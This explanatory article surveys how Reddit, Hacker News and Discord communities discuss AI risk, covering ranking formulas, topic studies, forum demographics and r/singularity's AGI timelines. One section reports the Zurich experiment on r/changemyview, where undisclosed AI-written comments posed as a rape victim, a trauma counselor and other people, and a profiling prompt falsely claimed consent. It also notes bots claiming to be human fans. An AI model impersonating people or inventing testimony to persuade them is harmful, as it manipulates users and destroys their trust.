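# How Reddit, Hacker News and Discord Communities Discuss AI Risk

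## The platforms, the communities and how a post becomes visible

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes serious harm. Researchers debate it in papers and on specialist sites, while a much wider public debates it on three general platforms: Reddit, a collection of topic forums; Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers; and Discord, a chat service whose communities mostly don't appear in search results. On these platforms "AI risk" often means human extinction or loss of human control over AI, but it can also mean lost jobs, fraud, or a web full of AI-generated pictures.

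Reddit averaged 130.3 million daily and 515.2 million weekly users in the third quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Reddit's Estimated Visits Fell 13% in October* (2026). Only a small part of Reddit's traffic concerns AI, and even less concerns its dangers.

### Terms and labels

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Definitions vary, so two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may agree about what current systems can do. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself so fast that the future becomes unpredictable. The mathematician John von Neumann used the word in roughly this sense in the 1950s, and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized it. Vinge expected the singularity before 2030, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected it around 2045. Forum users call a person's estimate of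 when AGI or any later milestone will arrive their "timeline".

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The two are linked by the fear that a badly aligned system far more capable than people would be impossible to correct. But a well-aligned system in the hands of a tyrant could still be a catastrophe, and a chatbot that flatters its users is misaligned without threatening anyone's survival.

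A doomer is someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. The label is often hostile, and people sometimes apply it to anyone who thinks the chance of disaster is worth discussing. An accelerationist wants AI developed as fast as possible and calls people who want to slow it down "decels". Accelerationists tend to accept their own label, and many adopted the tag "e/acc", for effective accelerationism, which spread on Twitter from 2022. A third group, which is large on Reddit, fits neither label. For example, an illustrator who objects to image generators may want AI stopped but regard talk of superintelligence as company hype.

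### How each platform works

Reddit consists of subreddits, topic forums whose names begin with "r/". A user submits a link, picture or text, and other users vote it up or down and comment underneath. The votes also count toward the author's karma, a running total of points. Volunteer moderators write each subreddit's rules, remove posts and ban people. Anyone who dislikes how a subreddit is moderated can easily open another on the same subject, which has shaped the AI forums a good deal. Since March 31, 2026, Reddit has limited each moderator to five communities with more than 100,000 weekly visitors, according to The Express Tribune's *Reddit plans to retire r/popular in favor of personalized feeds* (2025).

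Hacker News belongs to Y Combinator, a company that funds startups, and paid moderators look after the whole site. It has no sub-forums, and everyone sees the same front page, which ranks stories roughly by votes divided by time, according to *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009). An essay on AI extinction therefore competes for space with database releases and articles on old computers, among readers who did not come specifically for AI.

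A Discord server is a set of chat rooms called channels, such as ones for announcements, introductions, particular subjects or voice chat. The server's creator assigns roles that determine who can read, write or delete messages in each channel. People join by invitation or link. Messages appear in the order they are sent, and readers can react with emoji, but no votes move a message up or down. Who sees a message depends on who is in the channel at the time, unless a moderator pins it or notifies the members. On a busy server, a message may scroll out of view within minutes, and it reaches outsiders mainly when somebody posts a copy or screenshot elsewhere.

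Reddit is easier to study than Discord because its posts are publicly archived. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used two public archives, Pushshift and Arctic Shift, to collect 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits over three and a half years. A Discord server has no comparable record unless a member exports it, so most counts of who posts what, and how often, come from Reddit.

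### The main communities

The table lists the communities discussed most often below. Its post counts cover the period from November 30, 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 15, 2026. The exact creation dates for three subreddits come from *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025), a study of 39 AI-related subreddits. The description of r/LocalLLaMA comes from *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of that forum. A dash marks a missing figure.

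| Community | Purpose | Started | Size or activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/singularity | The singularity, AGI and related technology | January 28, 2008 | 98,261 posts |
| r/accelerate | Discussion among people who want faster AI progress | — | — |
| r/ControlProblem | How to keep AI that outstrips people under control | August 29, 2015 | — |
| r/Futurology | Future technology and society in general | 2011 | Default subscription for new Reddit accounts from 2014 |
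| r/ChatGPT | Using and discussing OpenAI's chatbot | Late 2022 | 412,950 posts |
| r/LocalLLaMA | Open-weight models that people run on their own machines | March 10, 2023 | In the top 1% of subreddits by size, April 2025 |
| r/antiai | Opposition to generative AI | March 2025 (first post) | 47,035 posts |
| Hacker News | Technology and startup news | 2007 | — |
| EleutherAI (Discord) | Open research on language models | 2020 | — |
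| PauseAI (Discord) | Campaign to halt development of the most powerful AI | 2023 | — |

r/LocalLLaMA is a forum about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. It is named after Meta's LLaMA family of models, but its users have long discussed other models that people can run at home.

The table omits member counts because Reddit no longer shows them on subreddit pages. In September 2025 it replaced them with two other numbers, Visitors and Contributions, as Tubefilter (2025) reported. Both are weekly figures, averaged over the previous 28 days. "Member counts don't tell the whole story," the company said in a statement quoted by Social Media Today. Most subreddits let people post and comment without joining, and people who lose interest seldom leave.

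r/singularity is a good illustration. The Hive Index, a directory of online communities, put it at roughly 4.0 million members in November 2026. By the directory's yearly figures, about 3.4 million of them joined in 2023 and 2024, and only 223,000 in 2026. These are a third party's estimates and deserve some caution. If they are even approximately right, the total mostly records a rush after ChatGPT and gives little idea of how many people read the forum this week.

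Post counts avoid that problem and rank the forums differently. r/antiai received its 47,035 posts in about 15 months, or about 3,100 a month. r/singularity, which is seventeen years older and has far more members, averaged about 2,300 a month over the period Zhang and colleagues covered, and r/ChatGPT averaged about 9,700.

A post may contain little or no text. Before analyzing the text, Zhang and colleagues discarded posts that an author had deleted or a moderator had removed, and posts with fewer than five words in the body. That left 48% of the posts on r/antiai, 37% on r/ChatGPT and 31% on r/singularity. More than two thirds of submissions to r/singularity were therefore links, pictures or headlines with almost no body text, or posts that had been deleted or removed. Most studies work from the text of posts, so they cover only the minority with more text.

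### Reddit's "hot" formula

With thousands of posts a month, most sink unread, and the order of the page does much to determine which ones do not. For years Reddit published its source code, so the rule behind its "hot" order is public. A programmer, alfg (2012), in *Reddit ranking algorithm*, rewrote it in a few lines of Python, and Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, analyzed a slightly later version:

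$$\text{hot} = y \cdot \log_{10}(z) + \frac{t}{45000}$$

$z$ is the absolute difference between a post's upvotes and downvotes, or 1 if they are equal. $y$ is 1 if the post has more upvotes than downvotes, −1 if it has fewer and 0 if they are equal. $t$ is the time of posting, in seconds since a fixed moment in December 2005.

Suppose an essay posted at 9:00 a.m. collects 100 net votes, and a news link posted at 9:30 p.m. the same day collects 10. The base-10 logarithm of the votes is 2 for the essay and 1 for the link. The link also gains 1 point for being posted 12.5 hours later, because the formula divides the difference in seconds, 45,000, by 45,000. The two posts tie, and one more upvote would put the link ahead. In general, ten times the votes offsets 12.5 hours of age. MIT Open Learning, the university's online-teaching arm, gives the same interval in notes on its forum software, which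 borrowed the rule.

Doubling a post's votes makes up for about three hours and 46 minutes of age, and a post that is one hour older than another needs about 20% more votes to rank equally. Because the scale is logarithmic, going from 1 vote to 10 lifts a post as much as going from 10 to 100. The few people who browse new submissions therefore have far more influence over a post's fate than the hundreds who vote once it is prominent.

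Older posts fall in the ranking because newer posts start with higher scores. The formula does not include the current time, so a post's score does not decay as it ages.

Miller wanted to know whether the rule made sense, and so worked out what an ideal one would look like. The model assumes that a reader reloads the page at random moments, gains one unit from a new post they like, loses one from a new post they dislike, and gets nothing from a post they have already seen. With $U$ upvotes, $D$ downvotes and an age of $a$ seconds, the expected value of showing the post is

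$$\frac{U-D}{U+D+2}\; e^{-\lambda a}$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate at which the reader reloads. Take the logarithm and the result is very nearly Reddit's formula, tuned for someone who visits every 5.43 hours. One piece is missing from Reddit's version, the division by total votes.

That omission matters for a subject as divisive as AI. Reddit's published formula gives the same score to a post with 100 upvotes and no downvotes as to one with 600 upvotes and 500 downvotes, since each has a net 100. Before any allowance for age, Miller's formula gives the first post about 0.98 and the second about 0.09. Under Reddit's formula, a post that divided a forum almost evenly could therefore rank alongside one that almost everybody liked, if enough people voted. Miller acknowledged that the substitute also has a flaw, since it treats every liked post as equally valuable and so moves exceptional ones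 down too fast.

Reddit ranks comments differently from posts. *What Is Reddit?*, an academic introduction to the site, describes a default order that puts the highest-scoring comments at the top. Readers can switch to "controversial", which raises comments with many upvotes and many downvotes. Few people scroll to the bottom of a long thread, so readers often mistake the top comments for the opinion of the whole forum.

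A small difference between the two published versions had large effects on unpopular posts. In alfg's code, the sign of the net vote applied to the time term. A post from April 2012 with one more upvote than downvotes scored about 4,471. The same post with one more downvote than upvotes would have scored about −4,471, lower than any post with a positive balance in Reddit's history. Two or three hostile early readers could bury a submission for good. In the version that Miller analyzed, the sign applies only to the votes. A net score of −1 doesn't lower a post's ranking, and a net score of −10 lowers it as much as 12.5 hours of age.

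### What decides visibility now

Reddit stopped publishing its code in 2017, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the old ranking formula it still uses. The company has described its current methods only in general terms. According to Social Media Today, the home feed, which is the page a logged-in user sees first, applies machine learning to that person's votes, subscriptions, posts and comments to predict what they will enjoy. Two subscribers to r/singularity may therefore see quite different posts there.

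The best outside evidence concerns r/popular, a feed that collects busy posts from across the site. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues recorded the feed's top 100 posts every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023 and analyzed a random sample of 10,000. Posts lasted 6.1 hours there on average, and recent activity mattered most. A post with twice as many votes in the previous ten minutes as another had 161% higher odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later. Twice as many total comments went with 92% higher odds.

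Those are correlations, and a good post would attract comments and keep its place anyway. So the researchers also compared posts that had been about equally likely to draw a burst of comments, some of which did and some did not. More than 11 comments in ten minutes raised a post's odds of moving up by about 11%. Moving up at least one place in turn raised the rate of new comments by about 8%, so these small effects reinforce each other every few minutes.

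Many users suspect that Reddit promotes quarrels because anger keeps people on the site. Chan and colleagues tested a version of this by counting toxic comments and comments moderators had removed. A larger share of such comments had no meaningful effect on whether a post rose or fell, except that top-ten posts with an especially large share had about 13% higher odds of staying there. Arguments seem to help a post mainly by adding many comments, and friendly comments would help as much.

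It is unclear how far this applies to the AI forums. The data end about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the typical post in the sample scored about 13,000, which few posts about alignment will reach. Reddit may also use a different rule to rank posts within a single subreddit.

In December 2025 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that new users would no longer see r/popular by default. In a post summarized in heise online's *More personalization*, he wrote that "r/popular sucks" and that it gave the false impression that the whole site shared one culture. The Express Tribune added that the feed mainly reflected the tastes of the most active users. An alarming post about AI could once reach millions of people who had never looked for the subject, but its reach now depends more on Reddit's prediction of who would want to read it.

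Search engines also bring strangers to Reddit, but fewer than they used to. In October 2026 Reddit was losing more than a million search referrals a week, IBTimes UK reported, and Huffman blamed Google's AI-written answers, which give people less reason to click through. The drop was largest among visitors without accounts. Reddit planned to test a site mainly for logged-in users in some countries outside the United States. If both trends continue, a larger share of the people reading threads about AI risk will already follow the subject.

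## What the posts are about and who writes them

People on Reddit's AI forums write mostly about products. r/ChatGPT supplied 44% of the posts that Zhang and colleagues collected. Even on forums named for AI's dangers, only a minority of posts are about extinction or loss of control. Jobs, art and machine consciousness usually account for a few percent each. All these shares are rough, because each study categorizes posts differently and software did most of the sorting.

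### How software finds topics

Researchers can't read hundreds of thousands of posts, so they often use topic modelling, a family of methods that group texts by their wording without a preset list of subjects. Older versions count words and ignore their order, so they treat "AI will replace doctors" and "doctors will replace AI" as identical. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) used a newer kind that takes word order into account.

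BERTopic, one of the newer tools, converts each comment into a list of numbers so that comments with similar meanings lie close together. It then finds dense clusters and picks out the words that are far more common in each cluster than elsewhere. A researcher reads those words and names the cluster.

*Topics, Temporal Patterns, and Network Characteristics of AI-Related Discourse on Reddit* (Yang, Han and Diesner, 2025) models the topics of 26 AI subreddits from 2005 to early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release. Self-driving cars were a vanishing topic and the metaverse a short-lived one. The replacement of workers was an emerging topic, and one labelled "Civilization and AI" had returned after fading. Most emerging and returning topics were associated with spread, depth or controversy in their discussions, while vanishing and short-lived topics were not.

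*Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits, dated November 30, 2022 to June 8, 2023 and found by searching for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "OpenAI". A topic model, BERTopic, identified 232 topics. The largest, on consciousness and intelligence, had 1,488 comments, or 4.4% of the total. Art had 745 and job automation 581. None of the ten largest topics was about extinction, but those ten cover only 29% of the comments.

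Users of technical forums talked more about the models, while users of general forums such as r/Futurology talked more about social effects such as job losses. Comments on the technical forums were more positive in tone and used more emotional words, both positive and negative. The grouping is debatable, though, because Qi and colleagues counted r/singularity as technical, and it supplied 44% of the comments in the technical group. They also included r/aiwars, although its main topic was art.

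Their second-largest topic shows how the method can mislead. They named it "AI in Gaming and Strategy" because its typical words included "game", "play" and "win", and it dominated r/wallstreetbets, a forum for stock traders. Traders call a bet a "play", so the cluster probably mixes comments about chess with comments about the stock market. In the comment printed as its example, the writer argues that human brains are more flexible than any chess program, which would fit better under intelligence. A comment about extinction could likewise have landed under consciousness, AGI or the effects of AI on society, depending on its vocabulary, so the absence of extinction from the top ten topics doesn't mean that nobody raised it.

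Researchers can check the clusters using human judgment. Anthis and colleagues read the texts most typical of each topic and discussed the topics with 57 AI professionals, though their material came from newspapers and Twitter.

### Trust, dependency and extinction

Pessianzadeh and colleagues chose their categories in advance. Five crowd workers labelled each of 2,690 posts, and the team kept the 2,227 on which at least three agreed. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then sorted all 230,576 posts, which dated from November 2022 to June 2025. It labelled 31% as expressing trust in generative AI, 26% distrust, 41% neither and 1% both. The balance shifted somewhat around model releases. Mixed feelings are probably more common than 1%, because the model caught only 15% of the test-set posts that people had labelled as expressing both.

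Personal use was the main reason for both trust and distrust. Among the distrustful, the most common complaint was that the tools are unreliable, which the models detected in 56,257 posts. They detected "malevolence", a belief that the AI has harmful or malicious intent, in 10,303 posts, or about 4% of the collection. That category comes closest to fear of a hostile machine, but it is a poor measure of concern about AI risk because people can expect a catastrophe from a system that intends no harm.

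The 4% also depends on how many workers had to agree on a label. In the hand-labelled sample, 332 posts counted as expressing malevolence if one worker's vote was enough, but only 60 did if a majority had to agree. The team used the looser rule to choose its models for the full collection, so the figure may be too high.

*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) gives the most direct count of posts about extinction. Its dataset is 2,428 posts, dated 2023 to 2025, from r/AIDangers, which covers AI risks in general, and r/ChatbotAddiction, where people describe compulsive use and attempts to quit. Language models helped develop 14 themes and then assigned each post one main theme. The theme counts add up to only 1,185 posts, fewer than half of those collected. Of these, 146 (12.3%) were about "alignment, existential and agentic risks",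 slightly fewer than the 176 about addiction and dependency.

Pooling two such different forums obscures what each one discusses. Four of the themes (addiction, recovery, coping and mental harm) presumably come mostly from r/ChatbotAddiction. Of the 728 posts outside those themes, 20% are about alignment and existential risk, which is a better guess at the share in r/AIDangers than the pooled figure. Adding posts on technical safety, some of which also concern control, brings the share to 30%. The rest are about jobs, regulation, deepfakes, privacy and the running of the forum.

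The table sets the two studies side by side. The categories match only loosely.

| Subject | Qi and colleagues: 33,912 comments across Reddit, 2022–2023 | Zhu and colleagues: 1,185 posts from two forums on AI harm, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or loss of control | Not among the ten largest topics | 12.3% |
| Jobs | 1.7% | 8.6%, with other economic and social disruption |
| Consciousness | 4.4%, with intelligence | 6.8%, with other philosophical and narrative themes |
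| Art | 2.2% | 4.1%, with other cultural themes |
| Using chatbots | 6.2%, on prompts and GPT applications | 38.6%, on dependency, recovery, coping and mental harm |

Zhu and colleagues ran an emotion classifier on the posts and found more fear in those about control and technical risk, and more sadness and disgust in those about dependency. One person was "genuinely terrified" after following experts on AI risk. Another had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with the same chatbot. Zhu and colleagues caution that people with extreme experiences may be more likely to post.

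### Who the authors are

Researchers know much less about who writes the posts than about their content. Reddit accounts are pseudonymous, so content studies usually have little more than a username. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025), a survey of 5,022 US adults, found that a growing share use Reddit. MediaPost's *It's A Social Dilemma* (2025), which drew on the same survey, reported that people under 30 are far more likely to use it than older people. These findings describe US adults' use of Reddit as a whole, so they don't show whether people who post about AI are younger, more often male or more often American than other Reddit users.

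The evidence on posters' occupations is indirect. Pessianzadeh and colleagues had GPT-5.1 infer from each post what kind of person wrote it. Trust outweighed distrust among apparent developers, academics, technology workers and business leaders, while distrust was more common among apparent ethicists and members of the general public. The model agreed fairly well with human labellers, but they also saw only the post, so either could mistake someone writing about debugging for a developer.

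A few people can also write a large share of a forum's comments. In Qi and colleagues' collection, accounts averaged 1.3 comments on r/technology, 2.5 on r/singularity and 4.9 on r/aiwars, where 249 accounts wrote 1,227 comments. Counting comments therefore gives more weight to people who comment often.

Polls give some sense of how far the forums differ from the public. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) summarizes a 2024 Pew survey of more than 5,000 US adults and more than 1,000 published AI researchers. The researchers were much more optimistic than the public about what AI would do for medicine, the economy and education.

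Loakman and Lin's own 2025 survey had similar results. Of 212 members of the public, 90% opposed training AI on copyrighted work without consent, compared with 64% of 76 academics and industry professionals. About 74% of the public strongly rejected the idea that AI can be creative, compared with 32% of the academics and professionals. The respondents were mostly European volunteers, some recruited on Reddit, so the percentages don't represent any country's population.

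By comparison, trust slightly exceeds distrust on Reddit's AI forums, which suggests that these forums, except those that exist to oppose AI, attract people who like the tools. But people can trust a chatbot without being optimistic about AI. One post that the crowd workers labelled as trust praised ChatGPT's help with physics and then asked whether the author had just made a teacher's job obsolete.

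### The experiment on r/changemyview

A language model can also guess people's age, sex and politics from their old posts. Researchers at the University of Zurich did this to Reddit users without asking them. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used AI-written comments to answer posts on r/changemyview, a forum with about 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a delta to anyone whose reply they find persuasive. The researchers told neither the users nor the moderators about the AI comments, although the forum's rules forbid undisclosed ones.

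The team's draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure. Software assigned each post at random to one of three treatments:

- In the generic treatment, the models saw only the post.
- In the personalized treatment, a model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics.
- In the community treatment, the replies came from a model trained further on comments that had earned deltas.

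The system drafted 16 replies, another model chose a winner in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, typically after a delay of about 15 minutes. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduced the profiling prompt, which contained the false statement that the users had given informed consent.

Personalized replies earned deltas 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, so profiling people added almost nothing measurable. Community-style replies earned them 9% of the time, and human replies about 3%.

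The advantage over humans is harder to judge. The team commented on 1,061 posts but dropped those that were later missing from the forum, which left 478. The Decoder counted 137 deltas across all 1,783 AI comments, or 7.7%, which is still above the human rate but less than half the headline figure. A delta shows that a poster conceded a point in public, but not whether they still held the new view a week later.

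The AI accounts also lied. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. They found that 43% claimed an identity and 65% appealed to personal experience. Accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Some of the comments' persuasive power may therefore have come from false testimony, which people can also use.

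According to the draft, no user ever voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments. But Reddit's own systems shadow-banned 21 of the team's 34 initial accounts within two weeks, which hid their comments from everyone else, Ho reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* for The Washington Post. The other 13 stayed active for months.

The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum on April 26. The team argued that people behave differently when they know they are in a persuasion study, and that malicious actors would not ask permission. The moderators answered that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the same forum, without experimenting on anyone who had not agreed.

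The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The project's leader received a formal warning. The team apologized, decided not to publish and stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried about harm to the forum. In a post quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), she asked, "Are people going to trust that they aren't engaging with bots?"

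Another team has since run a milder experiment on Reddit, also without consent. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), automated accounts gave awards to users. Some accounts said they were bots, and others claimed to be a "longtime fan and lurker". The researchers planned to inform people afterward with a single public post.

### AI-written and paid posts

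Ordinary users also post text that a model wrote for them. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) looked for such text in 51 large subreddits from 2022 to 2024. Their detector measures how closely a text follows the word choices a language model would make. To avoid false alarms, they examined only texts of at least 250 tokens (words or word fragments) and flagged only those the detector scored at 99% or higher.

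AI-generated text made up a small share of comments overall. The highest monthly share was 8.5%, on r/teenagers in February 2023. Debating forums had the least, and r/politics never passed 1.3%. AI-generated comments drew about as many votes as human ones. These shares are minimums because the strict detection threshold would miss most short comments and most text that people had reworked.

The share has probably risen since. About one in four web pages open to automated collection contained AI-generated text in August 2026, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), and the share had been growing by about eight percentage points a year. That rate may not hold for Reddit, where moderators remove posts and other users answer back. But the growth in AI-generated text makes newer studies of forum opinion harder to trust. Qi and colleagues removed bots in 2023 by looking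 for repeated patterns, which would miss a model that writes each comment afresh.

Some posts are disguised advertising. According to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026), the moderators of r/Biohackers, a forum on self-experimentation, accused sellers of peptides and hormone treatments in June 2026 of planting discussions so that AI chatbots would repeat their brand names. A typical post asked a vague, provocative question, and the product names appeared in the replies. Many of the accounts had long, normal-looking histories, and some may have belonged to real people who were paid to post. The moderators restricted both subjects to weekly threads. Companies selling AI tools have the same incentive on forums where people compare chatbots, although this complaint concerned only health products.

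## What r/singularity believes about when AGI will arrive

Members of r/singularity tend to expect AGI within years, and many display their predicted date beside their usernames. People were predicting a specific year for its arrival before the forum existed.

### A forum for readers of Kurzweil and Vinge

When r/singularity opened in January 2008, two well-known authors on the subject, Vinge and Kurzweil, had already given dates. *Is This the Singularity?* recounts Vinge's 1993 prediction that within thirty years people would be able to build machines of superhuman intelligence that could improve themselves. The mechanism came from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it would design a still better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". Vinge thought this might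 end in human extinction. Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005, was much more optimistic, and has long given 2029 as the date for human-level AI.

The forum took more of its mood from Kurzweil. According to its description, members study the creation of superintelligence, predict that it will happen in the near future, and believe people should act deliberately so that the singularity benefits humanity. This description makes belief in a fairly early date almost a condition of membership.

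For fifteen years, few people joined r/singularity. The Hive Index's estimates imply that it had fewer than 400,000 members before 2023, and Reddit's counter showed 2,264,966 in late April 2024. Most of the newcomers came because of a product, and many had never read Kurzweil. Long-time members complain that the newcomers brought the same worries found on every other large forum, about jobs, billionaires and fake pictures, and some of them left for r/accelerate.

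One day's posts from that April show the mix of topics. One member linked a technical paper on compressing a language model's working memory. Another wondered whether AI might one day control the bodies of monkeys, which would be cheaper to run than robots. A third kept buying hard drives for photographs that nobody had time to sort, assuming AGI would sort them.

Skeptics often say that AI trained on human writing must level off at human ability, which would affect the dates. In a post the same day, the member replied that intelligence is pattern recognition, and that DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, already recognized patterns better than people. The member expected that, with enough parameters, training on text and pictures would take other systems past people too. The argument is weaker for ordinary text, because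 AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, with a clear signal of who had won, and text contains no such signal. It is strongest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, the fields where forecasters were most surprised.

### Hopes, jokes and prophecy

Much of the talk is about what comes after AGI. Members hope for "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than a year to life expectancy each year, and for an income that doesn't depend on a job. On New Year's Day 2026, one member called the coming year the most exciting yet, citing AI, robotics, space travel, longevity research and self-driving vehicles.

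The jokes are hard to follow without some background. A 2024 post was titled just "Found Ilya", at a time when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had dropped out of public view after a dispute on the company's board. "It's so over" is a common reaction to an impressive AI-made video or picture, and it mixes alarm and admiration.

The dates beside the usernames are "flair", short labels that Reddit users can attach to their names in a particular forum. A typical one reads "AGI 2027, ASI 2029", where ASI (artificial superintelligence) means AI far beyond the most capable people. Users who display a date commit to it publicly, but they seldom define the terms or give a probability.

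Scholars of religion have seen something familiar in the hope that one coming event will end both work and death. The anthropologist Beth Singler compared two groups that expected AI to transform human life. One was a conference of about 60 people at a British university, organized by transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the body. The other was LessWrong, a forum where people argue about the dangers of AI. A speaker at the conference wanted to phase out suffering and raise the level of happiness people are born with. Singler called this outlook existential hope and LessWrong's existential despair, and argued that anxiety about the present underlies both.

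The older idea of an apocalypse includes a promise as well as a disaster. Early Christians expected an end to suffering, a perfect new world and new bodies for the righteous. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion on whom Singler draws, pointed out that prophets of AI promise much the same, with evolution or technological progress in place of God. Singler also noticed that people who expect an apocalypse search the present for signs of it. Neither of the groups Singler studied was r/singularity, but its members fit this description when they sift through charts and executives' remarks each day.

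The parallel helps explain why the forecast appeals to people, but it isn't evidence for or against the forecast. Unlike most prophets, r/singularity's members name near dates and abilities that an outsider can check.

### The annual prediction thread

Each New Year, r/singularity members predict in one thread when AGI, ASI and the singularity will arrive. The tenth thread appeared at the turn of 2026, so the custom goes back to about the start of 2017. That thread's host observed that members used to argue about whether generative AI was real progress at all, but by the end of 2025 they were asking whether it could plan, use tools, coordinate tasks and get results outside a test. The informal meaning of AGI changed with the question, from a machine that seems to think like a person toward one that gets a person's work done.

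The thread has no built-in count of answers. People reply in their own words, with their own definitions, and some give a range or a joke, so anyone who wants a median has to read the comments and interpret each one.

Even a careful count of comments would not measure what the forum believes, because people who are excited about AGI arriving soon may comment more often. Suppose 10,000 people see the thread and 1,000 of them expect AGI within three years. Half of those 1,000 comment, and so do 2% of the other 9,000. The thread then holds 500 early forecasts and 180 later ones. A reader counting comments would conclude that 74% of the forum expects AGI within three years, when the true figure is 10%. These numbers are invented, but nobody knows the real ones, so nobody can correct the count. A survey starts from a list of people to ask, so the researchers at least know how many declined.

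The answers are also skewed because members can see earlier ones before writing their own, votes push popular ones to the top, and people who lose faith in an early date may stop visiting. Comparing threads from different years is even harder because membership grew roughly tenfold after 2022. If the typical answer changed between 2022 and 2026, members may have changed their minds, or different people may have been answering.

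A single predicted year is also ambiguous. Suppose someone gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 6% in 2031, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year (the mode) is 2027, but the chance that AGI has arrived doesn't pass 50% until 2031 (the median). This person could accurately summarize the forecast as "AGI 2027" or "AGI 2031". Most polls ask for the median.

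### Polls of other groups

Katja Grace and colleagues run the best-known surveys of AI researchers, polling people who have published at leading conferences. Respondents' median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. Their median date for machines being able to take over all human jobs moved from 2164 to 2116, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The two questions sound similar, but the median answers in the second survey were 69 years apart.

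One explanation, given in the comments under Benjamin Todd's essay *The case for AGI by 2030*, is that people may always want a human priest or artist, even if a machine is technically better. The gap is a reason to be wary of comparing a label on r/singularity with a survey.

The Effective Altruism Forum is closer in spirit to r/singularity. Its users try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them worry about AI. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* asked them for a median year for AGI and for the singularity, with 21 possible answers from 2026 to "never". It defined AGI as AI that can do the intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do. The median answer was 2035 for AGI and 2038.5 for the singularity, and about 15% expected AGI by 2030. A 2023 LessWrong survey, whose questions the pollster had tried to match, gave 2030 for AGI and 2040 for the singularity.

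| Group | Milestone | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong users, 2023 | AGI | 2030 |
| Effective Altruism Forum users | AI does the intellectual tasks of expert humans | 2035 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| Superforecasters, as cited under Todd's essay | AGI | 2081 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do all human jobs | 2116 |

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of predicting political and economic events. Their date of 2081 is 46 years later than the Effective Altruism Forum's.

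The two forum polls share a weakness with the r/singularity thread, because people chose whether to answer. The Effective Altruism pollster suspected that members who work on AI were more likely to vote, and that the forum as a whole would give later dates. One commenter, who put the chance of AGI by 2035 below one in 10,000, used a random number generator to pick a median date, getting 2158 and then 2083 on a second try. The commenter saw no reason to think anyone else's method was better, arguing that nobody yet has a correct theory of intelligence from which to work out how hard it is to build.

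That objection is serious for a date fifty years off. It is weaker when systems are improving steadily on the relevant tasks, because a forecaster can then extend the measured trend without knowing how intelligence works.

r/singularity's timelines look much less unusual next to the general public's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early 2024 that AGI would arrive in five years, "give or take", which was in line with what the public already expected, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes expert forecasts also shifting over five years, from mid-century toward the near term. Kurzweil's prediction of 2029 was 31 years earlier than the researchers' median in 2022, but only six years earlier than the Effective Altruism Forum's.

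### Where the early dates failed

Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023 without a machine that improved itself beyond human control. More recent predicted dates have also passed. In April 2024 members were sharing a video by David Shapiro, a YouTuber who still predicted AGI that year and ASI soon after. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes a later Shapiro forecast: "The curve is steepening. ASI by 2026 or 2027 confirmed." A steepening curve can support that forecast but can't confirm it before ASI exists.

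That collection, on LessWrong, gathers many people's forecasts and checks those that had come due. Most of the predictions about 2025 overestimated progress. But checking only forecasts that have come due counts against early dates more than late ones. Someone who predicted in 2023 that AGI would arrive in 2025 has already been proven wrong, while someone who predicted 2060 may not be for decades, even if 2060 is the worse guess. Bold forecasts also attract more attention, so people are more likely to remember and record them. The failed early dates are therefore little evidence of how accurate the later ones will be.

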